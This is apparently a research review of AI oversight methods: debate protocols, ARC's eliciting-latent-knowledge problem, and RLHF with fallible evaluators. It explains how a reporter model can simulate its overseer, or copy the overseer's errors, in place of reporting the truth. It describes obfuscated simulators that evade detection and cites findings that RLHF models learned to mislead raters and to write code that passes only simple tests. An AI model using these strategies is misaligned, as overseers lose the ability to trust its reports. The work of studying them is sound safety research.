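This assumes that the second debater can find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many about physics, and found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend it in the same way, and so on. This produces a large argument with a few fatal errors, and neither debater knows where they are. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

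Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. An honest debater can use a fast test to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number and none above that number. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring RSA-2048, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime.

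A judge might learn to distrust arguments of this kind, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about the final claims to favour the honest side. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, an honest debater who objects to a step at random finds the flaw in about one debate in 10,000.

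Barnes and Christiano also used cross-examination, a form of the separated-provers idea. They save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is under dispute. A debater who shifts between two meanings of an ambiguous statement risks contradicting the copy. Cross-examination doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is has no need to change its answers.

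They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. An expert may be rightly 90 per cent confident in an answer yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### What honest play costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate so that the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and people judge that step. Because the whole argument is written out, a dishonest debater can't hide a flaw in a part that nobody has expanded. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

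Human judgments vary, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates a 75 per cent chance that people would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the other model objects, the developers ask a group of people. The first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to them. If changing every probability by a small amount δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most about K × δ, the number of human judgments needed grows with K². For an argument of a million steps, the method saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000.

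The debaters have to predict what people would say about each step, and the theorem assumes that they do so very accurately, so the protocol doesn't make the overseer costly to simulate. It rewards a debater for predicting what people would conclude after checking everything. That is useful if the full argument exists and each step is small enough for people to judge well. The 2023 paper gives this requirement as its main limitation, because powerful systems may know things for which there is no argument of manageable length that people can check. ARC's counterexample to AI-assisted science involves this kind of knowledge.

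Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates in which nobody writes out the whole argument. One model, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities for the subclaims and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim as the next question and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's next estimates differ from that probability in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, human judgment replaces the next estimate.

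Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If it does the same in the next round, the error there falls to about 1 point. The prover can't point to a large error, so it gets little reward. An honest prover does better against a dishonest estimator, which must at some point either switch to the truth, contradicting its earlier estimates, or be checked by the human judge. Rewards grow from round to round so that the prover's gain at that point outweighs all its earlier losses.

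The honest prover's guarantee requires that it can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is 1.5. With *d* rounds of splitting, the payoffs are roughly

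honest prover, against any estimator: at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover, against a suitable estimator: at most (share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. An argument split into three subclaims through eight levels has 6,561 final claims, and an opponent objecting at random would find a single flaw about once in that many debates. If any two subclaims are enough at every level, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after roughly 26 debates, ignoring constant factors. The estimator's cost, measured in queries to the prover, grows quickly with the number of subclaims. One term in it is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

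The theorem proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing it can't be run because every step needs the true answers, so it remains open whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The first preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The guarantees hold on average over questions, not for each one. When only unstable arguments are available, as may be common in mathematics, an honest prover can know the answer and still lose. The protocol doesn't remove systematic errors from the human judgments in the last round, so a prover that predicts those errors can still exploit them.

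Stability matters even without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They study proofs by a single model that relies on human judgments. Such proofs can't work for every computation, because the verifier has to check every judgment if a single error could change the result. They can work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgments and survives any 100 errors. A cheating prover has to falsify more than 100, and 300 random checks would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The prover must first commit to its record, which Chen and colleagues arrange with checksums, so that it can't change the record after learning which judgments the verifier wants to see.

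### Answers that are consistent and false

Consistency checks work only if false answers eventually conflict with one another, and there is a logical reason to think they may not. We can treat the overseer's labelled answers as a set of sentences, and a translator as a dictionary that links each word to something inside the predictor. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the sentences true. The intended dictionary links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled one might link it to the representation of eggs and change the links for other words so that the sentences are still true.

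By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation that makes them all true. First-order logic is a standard formal language for reasoning about objects and their properties. A reporter could therefore work out what the overseer would say and then construct a dictionary that makes it true. It would count as a translator, but its answers would be no more honest than a simulator's.

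More labels rule out many of the false dictionaries. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with diamonds and behave like coin flips. After 20 labelled clips, about 9.5 million of them will match every label by chance. After 50 clips, the chance that even one still matches is less than 1 per cent. Checks on how facts relate to one another rule out more candidates, since a scrambled dictionary would have to reproduce those relations too. A complexity penalty also counts against elaborate dictionaries.

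But, as with imitative generalization, no number of labels rules out a dictionary that links "the diamond is safe" to whatever makes a person believe it. A reporter that builds such a dictionary probably has to do the simulator's work first, so it doesn't obviously cheat with less computation. Still, developers who could guarantee a translator of some kind would have to make sure that it used the intended dictionary.

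Christiano and colleagues also suspect that some false but consistent story always exists. If none did, they argue, consistency would be enough to determine the truth, but people choosing between consistent explanations also rely on other preferences, such as for simple models that have worked before. They considered specifying a concept by a few facts, for example that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, and then searching for the function of the predictor's variables that fits these facts. This might take less information than a full translation, but the facts would also have to rule out the simulator, and it isn't clear that any set of facts can.

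Another option is to train the reporter to say what a given part of the predictor represents, using the judgments of experts who study the insides of networks. Its answers would then have to depend on the predictor's structure, but they would also copy the experts' systematic mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers agree because they reflect relationships that the predictor uses, while a simulator's agree because it looks for a consistent explanation of the footage. A reporter that found a way to pass every check would still be consistent for the wrong reason. The researchers could not yet define a "reason" precisely enough to build a training method on it.

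## Predicting an expensive overseer without running its reasoning

A network trained on enough of an overseer's verdicts may learn to guess them from the question alone, as an experienced lawyer can often guess how a judge will rule before the hearing. This is called *amortized prediction*, because training takes a lot of computation once and each guess afterwards takes very little. The developers supply the examples, since every verdict they pay for becomes a training label. Training only compares the network's verdicts with the overseer's, so the network doesn't have to reproduce the overseer's reasoning. This could undermine critiques, debates, adopted world models and consistency checks, which are all meant to increase the computation needed to simulate an overseer by lengthening its reasoning.

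### Many simulators at different prices

The break-even condition gave the simulator a single cost, C_S, and a single average loss from its mistakes, *m*. In practice there are many possible simulators, from a quick guess to a full replay of the overseer's procedure. Training that finds the lowest total compares all of them, so the translator has to beat

simulator's total = the lowest value of m(f) + λ × C(f) over every approximation f

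Here m(f) is the average loss from the verdicts that *f* guesses wrongly, and C(f) is the computation *f* uses per question. Suppose the overseer combines 10,000 small answers in 1,111 steps to reach its judgment. Suppose also that λ is 0.0001 and each wrong guess adds a loss of 1.

| Approximation | Units of computation | Verdicts guessed wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 20 | 4% | 0.042 |
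| Longer look | 200 | 1% | 0.030 |
| Full replay | 11,111 | 0% | 1.111 |

A translator that uses 250 units and disagrees with the overseer on 1 per cent of questions has a total of 0.035, which is far lower than the full replay's but higher than the longer look's. If the developers double the overseer's work, the full replay uses twice as many units and nothing else in the table changes. The extra work helps the translator only if it makes the shortcuts less accurate. If the longer look got 2 per cent of verdicts wrong, its total would rise to 0.040, above the translator's.

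A simulator can also combine a shortcut with the full procedure. If a 20-unit check settles 95 per cent of questions and the simulator replays the overseer's reasoning only for the rest, it uses about 576 units per question on average, a nineteenth of what the full procedure uses. The reporter that answered after 10 steps of the robbery took this kind of shortcut. Christiano and colleagues add that when each further step takes a lot of computation, a long search for an argument that already settles the answer can be worthwhile for a reporter, even if the search rarely succeeds.

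### Oversight schemes that need fast imitation to work

Developers usually can't run a strengthened overseer's full procedure on every answer, so several oversight schemes train a network to imitate it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the clearest case, *imitative amplification*, which repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person answering questions with M's help. Each round makes M stronger, which also strengthens Amp(M) and gives M a better target to imitate in the next round. This works only if M can match in one quick pass what the person and M produce together slowly.

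Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a version of this, called iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They recorded how a person chose subquestions and combined the replies, and trained a second network, the *human predictor*, to make the same decisions. They then replaced the person with the human predictor and trained the main model on the answers this automated overseer produced.

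One of the five tasks uses a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item. The model must find where a given item ends up after the rule is applied *k* times. To find where an item lands after 20 steps, the overseer asks where it lands after 10, then where the item there lands after 10 more. Repeating this halving down to single steps takes 63 lookups for a question about 63 steps. The trained model answers directly, using six layers of processing to read the permutation and three more to answer, so it is unlikely to be making the 63 lookups one after another.

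Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected that the trained model would generally not mirror the way the overseer splits up questions. They counted this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can take much less work than solving its pieces separately. A reporter that simulates an overseer need not follow the overseer's steps either.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. Learning the overseer's steps took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand times as many. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expect realistic tasks to need far more queries, because a model of a person's steps might have to be a good language model, but they think learning the steps will still take much less data than learning the tasks.

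When the replies to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive, the slow overseer answered with a question mark. The researchers left these cases out when they measured the fast model's accuracy, because the model could easily learn to predict them, and getting them right did not show that it had mastered the task.

These experiments don't show that a fast model can predict an overseer's false beliefs. A fixed algorithm stood in for the person, and it split the questions soundly, so an overseer with accurate assistants gave true answers. A network that had learned to solve the task would have given the same answers, so we can't tell from them whether it was a translator or a simulator. An overseer's mistakes could be much harder to predict than correct answers if they come from an error deep in a tree of subquestions, but easier if they come from a habit, such as trusting clear camera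 footage.

The other common stand-in for an overseer is a reward model, a network that learns to predict how the overseer would score an answer, so that developers can score millions of answers without asking the overseer. The SmartVault already has one, the model that imitates people's judgments of the forecast footage. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspect that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and then train a model to maximise it. ARC's long-term plan has a similar step, in which a person with AI assistance scores possible futures and the developers train a reward model on the scores. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the overseer's signal should be as good as if a person understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. Developers then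 use that signal to train a reward model or the system itself.

Once a reward model replaces the overseer, the trained system only has to predict the reward model. The overseer may have worked through 11,111 steps, but the training signal now comes from one pass through a network. If the reward model is the same size as the system in training, C_S is at most the compute needed for one more pass. Developers can avoid this by training only on answers that the full overseer judges, which is practical if there are few enough of them. The system then also has fewer verdicts from which to learn shortcuts, though the amplification experiments suggest that tens of thousands can be enough when the overseer is simple.

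People who expect these schemes to work must therefore expect fast networks to predict slow overseers well. They can consistently expect exceptions in rare, difficult cases, but the reward model will then fail in those cases too, and those are the cases for which the developers wanted a stronger overseer.

### How far a fast guess falls short

The Go program AlphaGo Zero allows a direct measurement because its developers rated the same trained network with and without its slow search procedure. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations. Each step, called a simulation, adds one new position and uses the network to evaluate it. The search favours the moves it has explored most often.

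Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's estimate of the result, *v*, with the actual result, *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The last term penalises large parameters, θ, with a weight *c*. The middle term is amortized prediction. It adds up over all moves *a* and falls as the network's immediate probabilities, p(a), approach the probabilities π(a) that the search reached after 1,600 simulations. In the loop DeepMind (2017) described, the updated network goes back into the search, so the next round has a better player to imitate.

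After 40 days and 29 million games, a tournament gave these ratings:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds over so large a gap, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 210,000 games. By then, the network had trained on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion positions. This is good evidence that a fast guess can remain much weaker than a slow procedure even after training on billions of examples.

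The network alone is also only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, whose search ran on 176 graphics processors. The formula gives it about a 37 per cent chance of winning a game against that program. The later network without search is therefore nearly as strong as the earlier program with search, although equal strength doesn't mean choosing the same moves, and nobody trained the network to imitate AlphaGo Fan. The gap between AlphaGo Zero's network and its own search persists because the search always uses the latest network. An overseer whose assistants improve along with the model could keep its lead in the same way, whereas a model could catch up with an overseer whose assistants are fixed, as the network nearly did with AlphaGo Fan. In the amplification experiments, too, the model always scored below the amplified overseer it was imitating, because each improvement in the model also improved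 the overseer.

The rating gap probably exaggerates how badly the network predicts the search. A simulator's loss depends on how often its guess differs from the verdict, while a single bad move can lose a Go game. If a player makes 100 moves per game and has a 1 per cent chance of choosing badly on each, about 63 per cent of its games contain at least one bad move. The network could therefore agree with the search on nearly every move and still lose most of its games.

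Go also differs from an overseer's verdicts in that the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, to predict the moves of expert human players. This network predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. So predicting the experts' moves and finding the best move were separate skills, and the training signal determined which one a network learned best.

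*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a base language model with one distilled on step-by-step medical reasoning. Its audit marks each written step as correct, wrong or uncertain, and excludes the uncertain ones from the error rates.

| Questions | Wrong steps, base model | Wrong steps, distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answered correctly (784) | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Both models answered wrongly (207) | 49.4% | 74.8% |

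On the questions that both models answered correctly, the distilled model's answers also contained about a quarter fewer steps that the audit judged (5,224 against 6,924), and its reasoning was worse. A student can therefore match answers without reproducing sound reasoning, which is what a simulator that uses little compute would do. The comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it answers without writing any steps, because the distilled model still writes them. The written steps may also leave out some of the computation that produced the answer.

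Measures of a reward model's accuracy don't show how well it simulates its raters. Developers commonly report how often the model prefers the same one of two answers as the raters do, which counts agreement with the raters' mistakes as well as with their sound judgments. Suppose the raters are wrong on 5 of 100 comparisons. A reward model would score 90 per cent if it matched 90 of their 95 correct choices and none of their mistakes, or if it matched 85 of the correct choices and all 5 mistakes. In the second case it has learned what fools the raters, and a system trained against it would learn to exploit that.

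### Judgments that should resist prediction

A function is *hard on average* if every fast program gets a large share of ordinary cases wrong. Cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. If an overseer's verdicts were hard on average, no amount of training would produce a fast way to predict them accurately.

How easily a simulator can predict the overseer depends largely on how the overseer combines its small answers. Suppose a verdict rests on 10,000 yes-or-no answers and the overseer goes with the majority. If 60 per cent of the answers are "yes", a simulator that works out 101 of them at random will reach the same verdict about 98 per cent of the time. But if the verdict depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, a simulator that leaves out a single answer, equally likely to be "yes" or "no", can only guess. When people judge a plan or an essay,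 they weigh many considerations, which is closer to taking a majority. Checking a proof is a mixed case. One bad step makes the proof fail, so a simulator has to check every step to be sure of finding it, but if 99 per cent of the proofs are sound, a simulator that always answers "sound" is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

Judgments that require a long chain of steps may also be hard to guess quickly. In Go, a *ladder* is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. People learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Working out a ladder means following one move after another, which might well be difficult for a network that evaluates the board in a single pass, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

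An overseer can also rely on evidence that the question doesn't contain. Suppose the SmartVault's owner waits until the reporter has answered, then sends someone to look at the pedestal and uses what they find as the label. The visitor finds the diamond missing in 2 per cent of the cases where the footage looks normal. A reporter can't learn to pick out those cases from footage alone, however much it practises. The direct translator gets them right if the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. A simulator could try to forecast the visitor's report, but an honest report depends on where the diamond is, so the simulator would need the same information as the translator.

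This fails if the SmartVault can interfere with the visit. Christiano and colleagues treat a visitor as one more sensor, and worry mainly that the SmartVault will incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. A reporter that had learned to predict reports would then repeat the forged one. Experiments and new evidence make the overseer hard to predict without knowing the facts, but only while the system can't control what the evidence shows.

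Changing the overseer during training also makes its verdicts harder to learn, because a predictor of the old overseer goes out of date. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had to keep retraining their human predictor because the person was responding to a model whose answers kept changing. In their tasks, the retraining kept up with these changes using the same few thousand to 24,000 queries. An overseer that also changed its standards or used new kinds of evidence would presumably be harder to predict.

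### Hard questions have to be in the training set

Training penalises a shortcut only for the mistakes that it makes on training questions. Suppose a share *h* of those questions is hard for the shortcut, and that on all the others the shortcut and the translator do equally well. On the hard questions, the translator's answer matches the overseer's label a fraction *r* of the time and the shortcut's a fraction *g*. If each mismatch adds a loss of ℓ, the translator wins when

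h × (r − g) × ℓ > λ × (C_T − C_f)

where C_f is the shortcut's computation. Suppose the translator matches 90 per cent of the hard labels and the shortcut 50 per cent, ℓ is 1, λ is 0.00001, and the translator uses 100 more units. The right side is 0.001, so more than 0.25 per cent of the training questions have to be hard, or over 25 in a set of 10,000. With only ten, training selects the shortcut, however good the overseer would have been on the hard questions that nobody asked.

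The overseer must also be right about the hard questions. If the translator matches only 40 per cent of the labels because the overseer is usually mistaken, the left side becomes negative, and each hard question that the developers add favours the shortcut. Developers who collect the most difficult cases they can find may make things worse. Christiano and colleagues would look for cases that are hard for a bad reporter but easy for someone who knows what happened, if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. They had no general recipe for such cases and would rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them one at a time.

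Coverage matters just as much for schemes that depend on the imitation succeeding. In iterated amplification, the training questions must include the kinds of subquestion the overseer asks, as well as the questions people care about. Otherwise the assistants answer subquestions they weren't trained on, and the amplified overseer builds on their mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise lists poor behaviour outside the training distribution as a problem that remains even with a good oversight signal.

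A shortcut will probably stop matching the overseer on questions unlike any in training, but by then training will already have selected it. Its answers to those questions may be neither honest nor what the overseer would say. Christiano and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a powerful model that reasons about how to achieve a low loss recognises that a question could not have come from the training set and gives pathological answers. To guard against this, developers would have to make the training questions hard to distinguish from the ones they will later ask, which is difficult if the later questions concern plans that no one could yet have devised.

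### A predictor that already models people

So far, the simulator has had to learn about its overseer from the labels, but a powerful predictor may already contain most of what it needs. Suppose a guard watches the SmartVault's monitor and sounds an alarm if the diamond seems to be missing. To predict whether the alarm will sound, the predictor has to infer what the guard will believe, so the guard's belief becomes one of its inferred variables, alongside the diamond's position. A reporter can read off either variable, so simulating the guard takes no more computation than translating.

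Researchers who search inside a network by hand could face the same problem. Christiano and colleagues note that they might look for a neuron that represents the diamond and instead find one that represents a person thinking there is a diamond. They suggest that the neuron's relationships to other neurons might reveal the mistake. For example, the neuron should depend on what the monitor shows if it represents the guard's belief, but not if it represents the diamond.

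Even when there is no guard in the scene, the reporter can use the part of the predictor that models people. It passes the forecast footage to that part and reports what a person is predicted to conclude. This removes much of the translator's advantage in description length when the predictor is small, because the simulator only has to specify where the predictor stores a person's model of the world and how to use it, not the whole model. A language model trained on human writing seems especially likely to contain a part that models people.

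Christiano and colleagues think some sharing of this kind is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. Christiano had made it the main example in his earlier writing on the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, had similar concerns. He expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict a set of labels would always involve predicting the person who provided them.

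ARC nevertheless chose not to rest its argument on borrowing. One reason is that a remedy for borrowing, such as hiding information about people, would still let the reporter build its own model of the overseer, which could still be simpler than translating. Developers would need something other than a preference for simple reporters to prevent this. A reporter with its own model behaves in most respects like one that borrows, so Christiano and colleagues regard it as the harder case and avoid remedies that work only against borrowing.

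ARC's other reason is that a reporter with its own model of people makes a simpler counterexample, which needs fewer assumptions and applies to predictors in any field, including a predictor of protein structures that has never had reason to represent a person. ARC's researchers call the change of focus a small step forward. The change makes sense for a method that has to work in the worst case. Developers who want to know which reporter a particular language model is likely to learn have more reason to worry about borrowing, since it makes simulation easy to learn even when the predictor is simple and the overseer's judgment is complicated.

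Representing people in the predictor might conceivably help the translator. One of ARC's counterexamples depended on a predictor that was very simple to describe, like the three rules of the Game of Life. A realistic predictor can't be that simple because it has to represent people and their instruments. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps the translator enough, because a simulator describes how people answer questions just as completely and takes less information to specify. Any advantage for the translator would have to come from the rest of the predictor, so the developers would be no closer to a solution.

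A predictor can reuse less of what it has learned about people when the overseer has AI assistants, because knowing how people behave doesn't necessarily tell it what they would conclude after a long debate or several thousand subquestions. But in amplification, the assistants are copies of the model being trained, so the model already has both main parts of its overseer, the assistants and a picture of the person. It still has to learn how the person uses the assistants' replies. In the amplification experiments, the human predictor learned this from at most 24,000 queries, but it was imitating a fixed algorithm on toy problems. A person's way of handling conflicting advice could take much longer to learn.

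## Models that know the truth and depart from it where the overseer errs

A model that knows the correct answers can also predict its overseer by starting from the truth and changing the answer where it expects the overseer to be wrong. A more accurate overseer makes this strategy more attractive, because the model has fewer answers to change. Such a reporter is a hybrid that contains a direct translator and answers honestly wherever the overseer judges correctly.

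A hybrid doesn't replay the critiques or subquestions behind each verdict, so it avoids most of the computation that developers hope a stronger overseer will require of a simulator. In the earlier comparison of shortcuts, a translator that used 250 units of computation and disagreed with the overseer on 1 per cent of questions had a total of 0.035, and the best shortcut had 0.030. If the translator can predict the overseer's mistakes with 20 more units, its total falls to 0.027, which is lower than both.

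### How the correction shrinks

An overseer usually makes several kinds of mistake. Training that finds the lowest total keeps the correction for kind *k* when

e_k × ℓ > λ × c_k

where e_k is the share of training questions on which the overseer makes that mistake, and c_k is the extra computation a reporter needs to foresee it. The cost of simulating the whole overseer, C_S, doesn't appear. Suppose that λ is 0.0001, that each mismatch adds a loss of 1, and that the SmartVault's owner makes three kinds of mistake (all the numbers are invented):

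| Mistake | Extra units to foresee it | Correction pays above | Owner alone | Owner with assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads dark footage | 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Takes a good replica for the diamond | 20 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Believes the picture after flawless tampering | 5 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the owner works alone, training keeps all three corrections, and the hybrid departs from the truth on 4.1 per cent of questions. With assistants, training keeps only the last correction, and the figure falls to 0.1 per cent. That correction takes little computation because the predictor has already inferred the tampering, so the reporter only has to check whether the footage shows any sign of it. To remove it, the developers would have to reduce the mistake it matches to fewer than 5 questions in 10,000, and assistants probably help least with tampering that leaves no trace.

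Those few answers can still determine what the SmartVault does. Suppose its search procedure considers 10,000 plans. Ten protect the diamond, ten steal it and fake the picture, and the rest fail visibly. The hybrid judges 99.9 per cent of the plans correctly, but half of the plans it approves are thefts. If plans that fake the picture are easier to find than plans that guard the diamond, the share of thefts will be higher.

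The reporter that answered after 10 steps of the robbery, once it could tell that people would believe the diamond was safe, is a hybrid because it follows the predictor's real inference. Christiano and colleagues point out that it can stop even sooner, since it only has to establish that a person is very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone. This is presumably enough because an unsure person gives no label. They also suggest that the SmartVault itself might do the tampering, since only that kind of tampering would lead this reporter to call the diamond safe.

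Several entrants to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) prize contest proposed training a model on a series of increasingly careful overseers, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objects that the model might learn to imitate an overseer who is slightly more careful than the last one in the series but still misses some tampering. Developers could tag each verdict with its overseer's place in the series, so that a model imitating one overseer throughout would fail to match the others' mistakes. The simplest model that fits would then probably describe how verdicts change along the series, and it would behave badly at places that no real overseer could have occupied. ARC allows that imitating the limit of such a series might be too slow or too complex, or might give the right answer to every question, but it thinks showing this would take a new argument.

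### Getting the translator out

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless count it as progress if developers can force a bad reporter to contain a translator. Nobody knows how to specify a translator directly, but training that yields a hybrid has produced one, or at least enough information to work one out. Developers would still have to separate the translator from the tricks around it, which would otherwise give bad answers.

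If the developers knew the tricks in advance, they could remove them fairly easily. Suppose the only trick is answering "Yes" when people won't notice a theft. The developers build that rule into the reporter by hand and train the rest of it under the same penalties. Because the best strategy includes a translator, training should produce one there. The developers then delete the rule and keep the translator. This defeats any particular counterexample, but nobody can list the tricks beforehand, because which ones score well depends on the predictor, the overseer and the training questions.

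Christiano and colleagues would therefore try imitative generalization, in which a search finds knowledge that a person then uses. An AI-assisted person plays the reporter's training game, aiming for a low loss and a low penalty. The search supplies whatever knowledge helps them score well, including the translator and the tricks. To get real answers, the developers ask the same person to use this knowledge to answer truthfully. The person knows which pieces describe the vault and which describe what earns a good score. Nothing in gradient descent favors keeping this distinction.

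For this to work, the search has to learn the tricks of the game at least as well as gradient descent does. People's prior judgment might give it an advantage, but the search must also express each trick in a form people can use, which may take more computation than building it directly into a network. Christiano and colleagues recognise that imitative generalization has the same competitiveness problem. The plan also assumes penalties under which translating improves a reporter's score, because if the best-scoring reporter only simulates the overseer, it contains no translator to extract.

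A hybrid may also contain only part of a translator. Other entrants proposed training a sequence of slightly more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising the difference between successive reporters. Translating from the first predictor might be easy, and each later step would then need only a small update. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that adopts a second way of modelling the world, as if it had tracked moving objects in the Game of Life and then began to track cells as well. At first it might average the two models' forecasts, with little weight on the new one. The translator needs a new dictionary for the new model from the start, while a simulator for that part could be much simpler. The reporter might then translate what the predictor knows through its old model and simulate people for the rest, so extracting its translator would recover only the older knowledge.

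Some small-scale evidence suggests that a model can give a false answer while the true one can still be read from its internal activity. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that read an answer from that activity, and scored answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Their best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to fit it. For example, if the score were 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.45 in untruthful ones, recovering 89 per cent would bring it to about 0.90.

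In these models the researchers chose the errors and already knew the right answers, and a single word marked the contexts in which the model would err. Developers who fit a probe to an overseer's labels have none of these advantages. The probe might find the overseer's belief instead of the truth, and the developers couldn't tell which from the labels.

### A simulator with scrambled workings

Some entrants proposed identifying a simulator by how useful it is for predicting people. Developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, or measure how much they have to change the reporter before it predicts people well. They could also compare its structure with that of a model known to predict people. Each test needs a way to measure how well a model predicts people, separate from how well it answers questions. One candidate is to test predictions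 of how people answer when they are unsure, because the training set leaves those cases out.

ARC calls its counterexample, the simulator with scrambled workings, the *deliberately obfuscated human simulator*. In the extreme case, it would use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that many researchers consider possible. This rewrites a program so that no efficient method can tell the result from a rewritten version of any other program of the same size and behaviour. People could run such a reporter but do essentially nothing else with it. ARC thinks that much simpler scrambling would defeat each of the tests. Unscrambling the reporter could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. In that case, the reporter would give the second model no head start, and the test result would be the same as for a translator.

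A simulator could escape the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors if it checked that it was connected to the right one. Two entrants proposed a stronger penalty, on any reporter that a small change, such as removing the check, would make work with many predictors. The same counterexample defeats this version, because scrambling can hide the check so thoroughly that no small change removes it.

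If scrambling makes a simulator ten times as complex, it still beats a translator twenty times as complex as the original simulator, but loses to one only five times as complex. Ordinary training gives no obvious incentive to scramble a simulator, but penalising recognisable simulators does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) raise a similar worry about current models in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its internal activity, may make the model better at avoiding detection.

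### What models learn from fallible evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for the human raters. In one task, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge it. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 9 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. In a programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people tended to check programs with simple tests. Approval rose by 14 points, and the model learned to write partly incorrect programs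 that passed people's checks.

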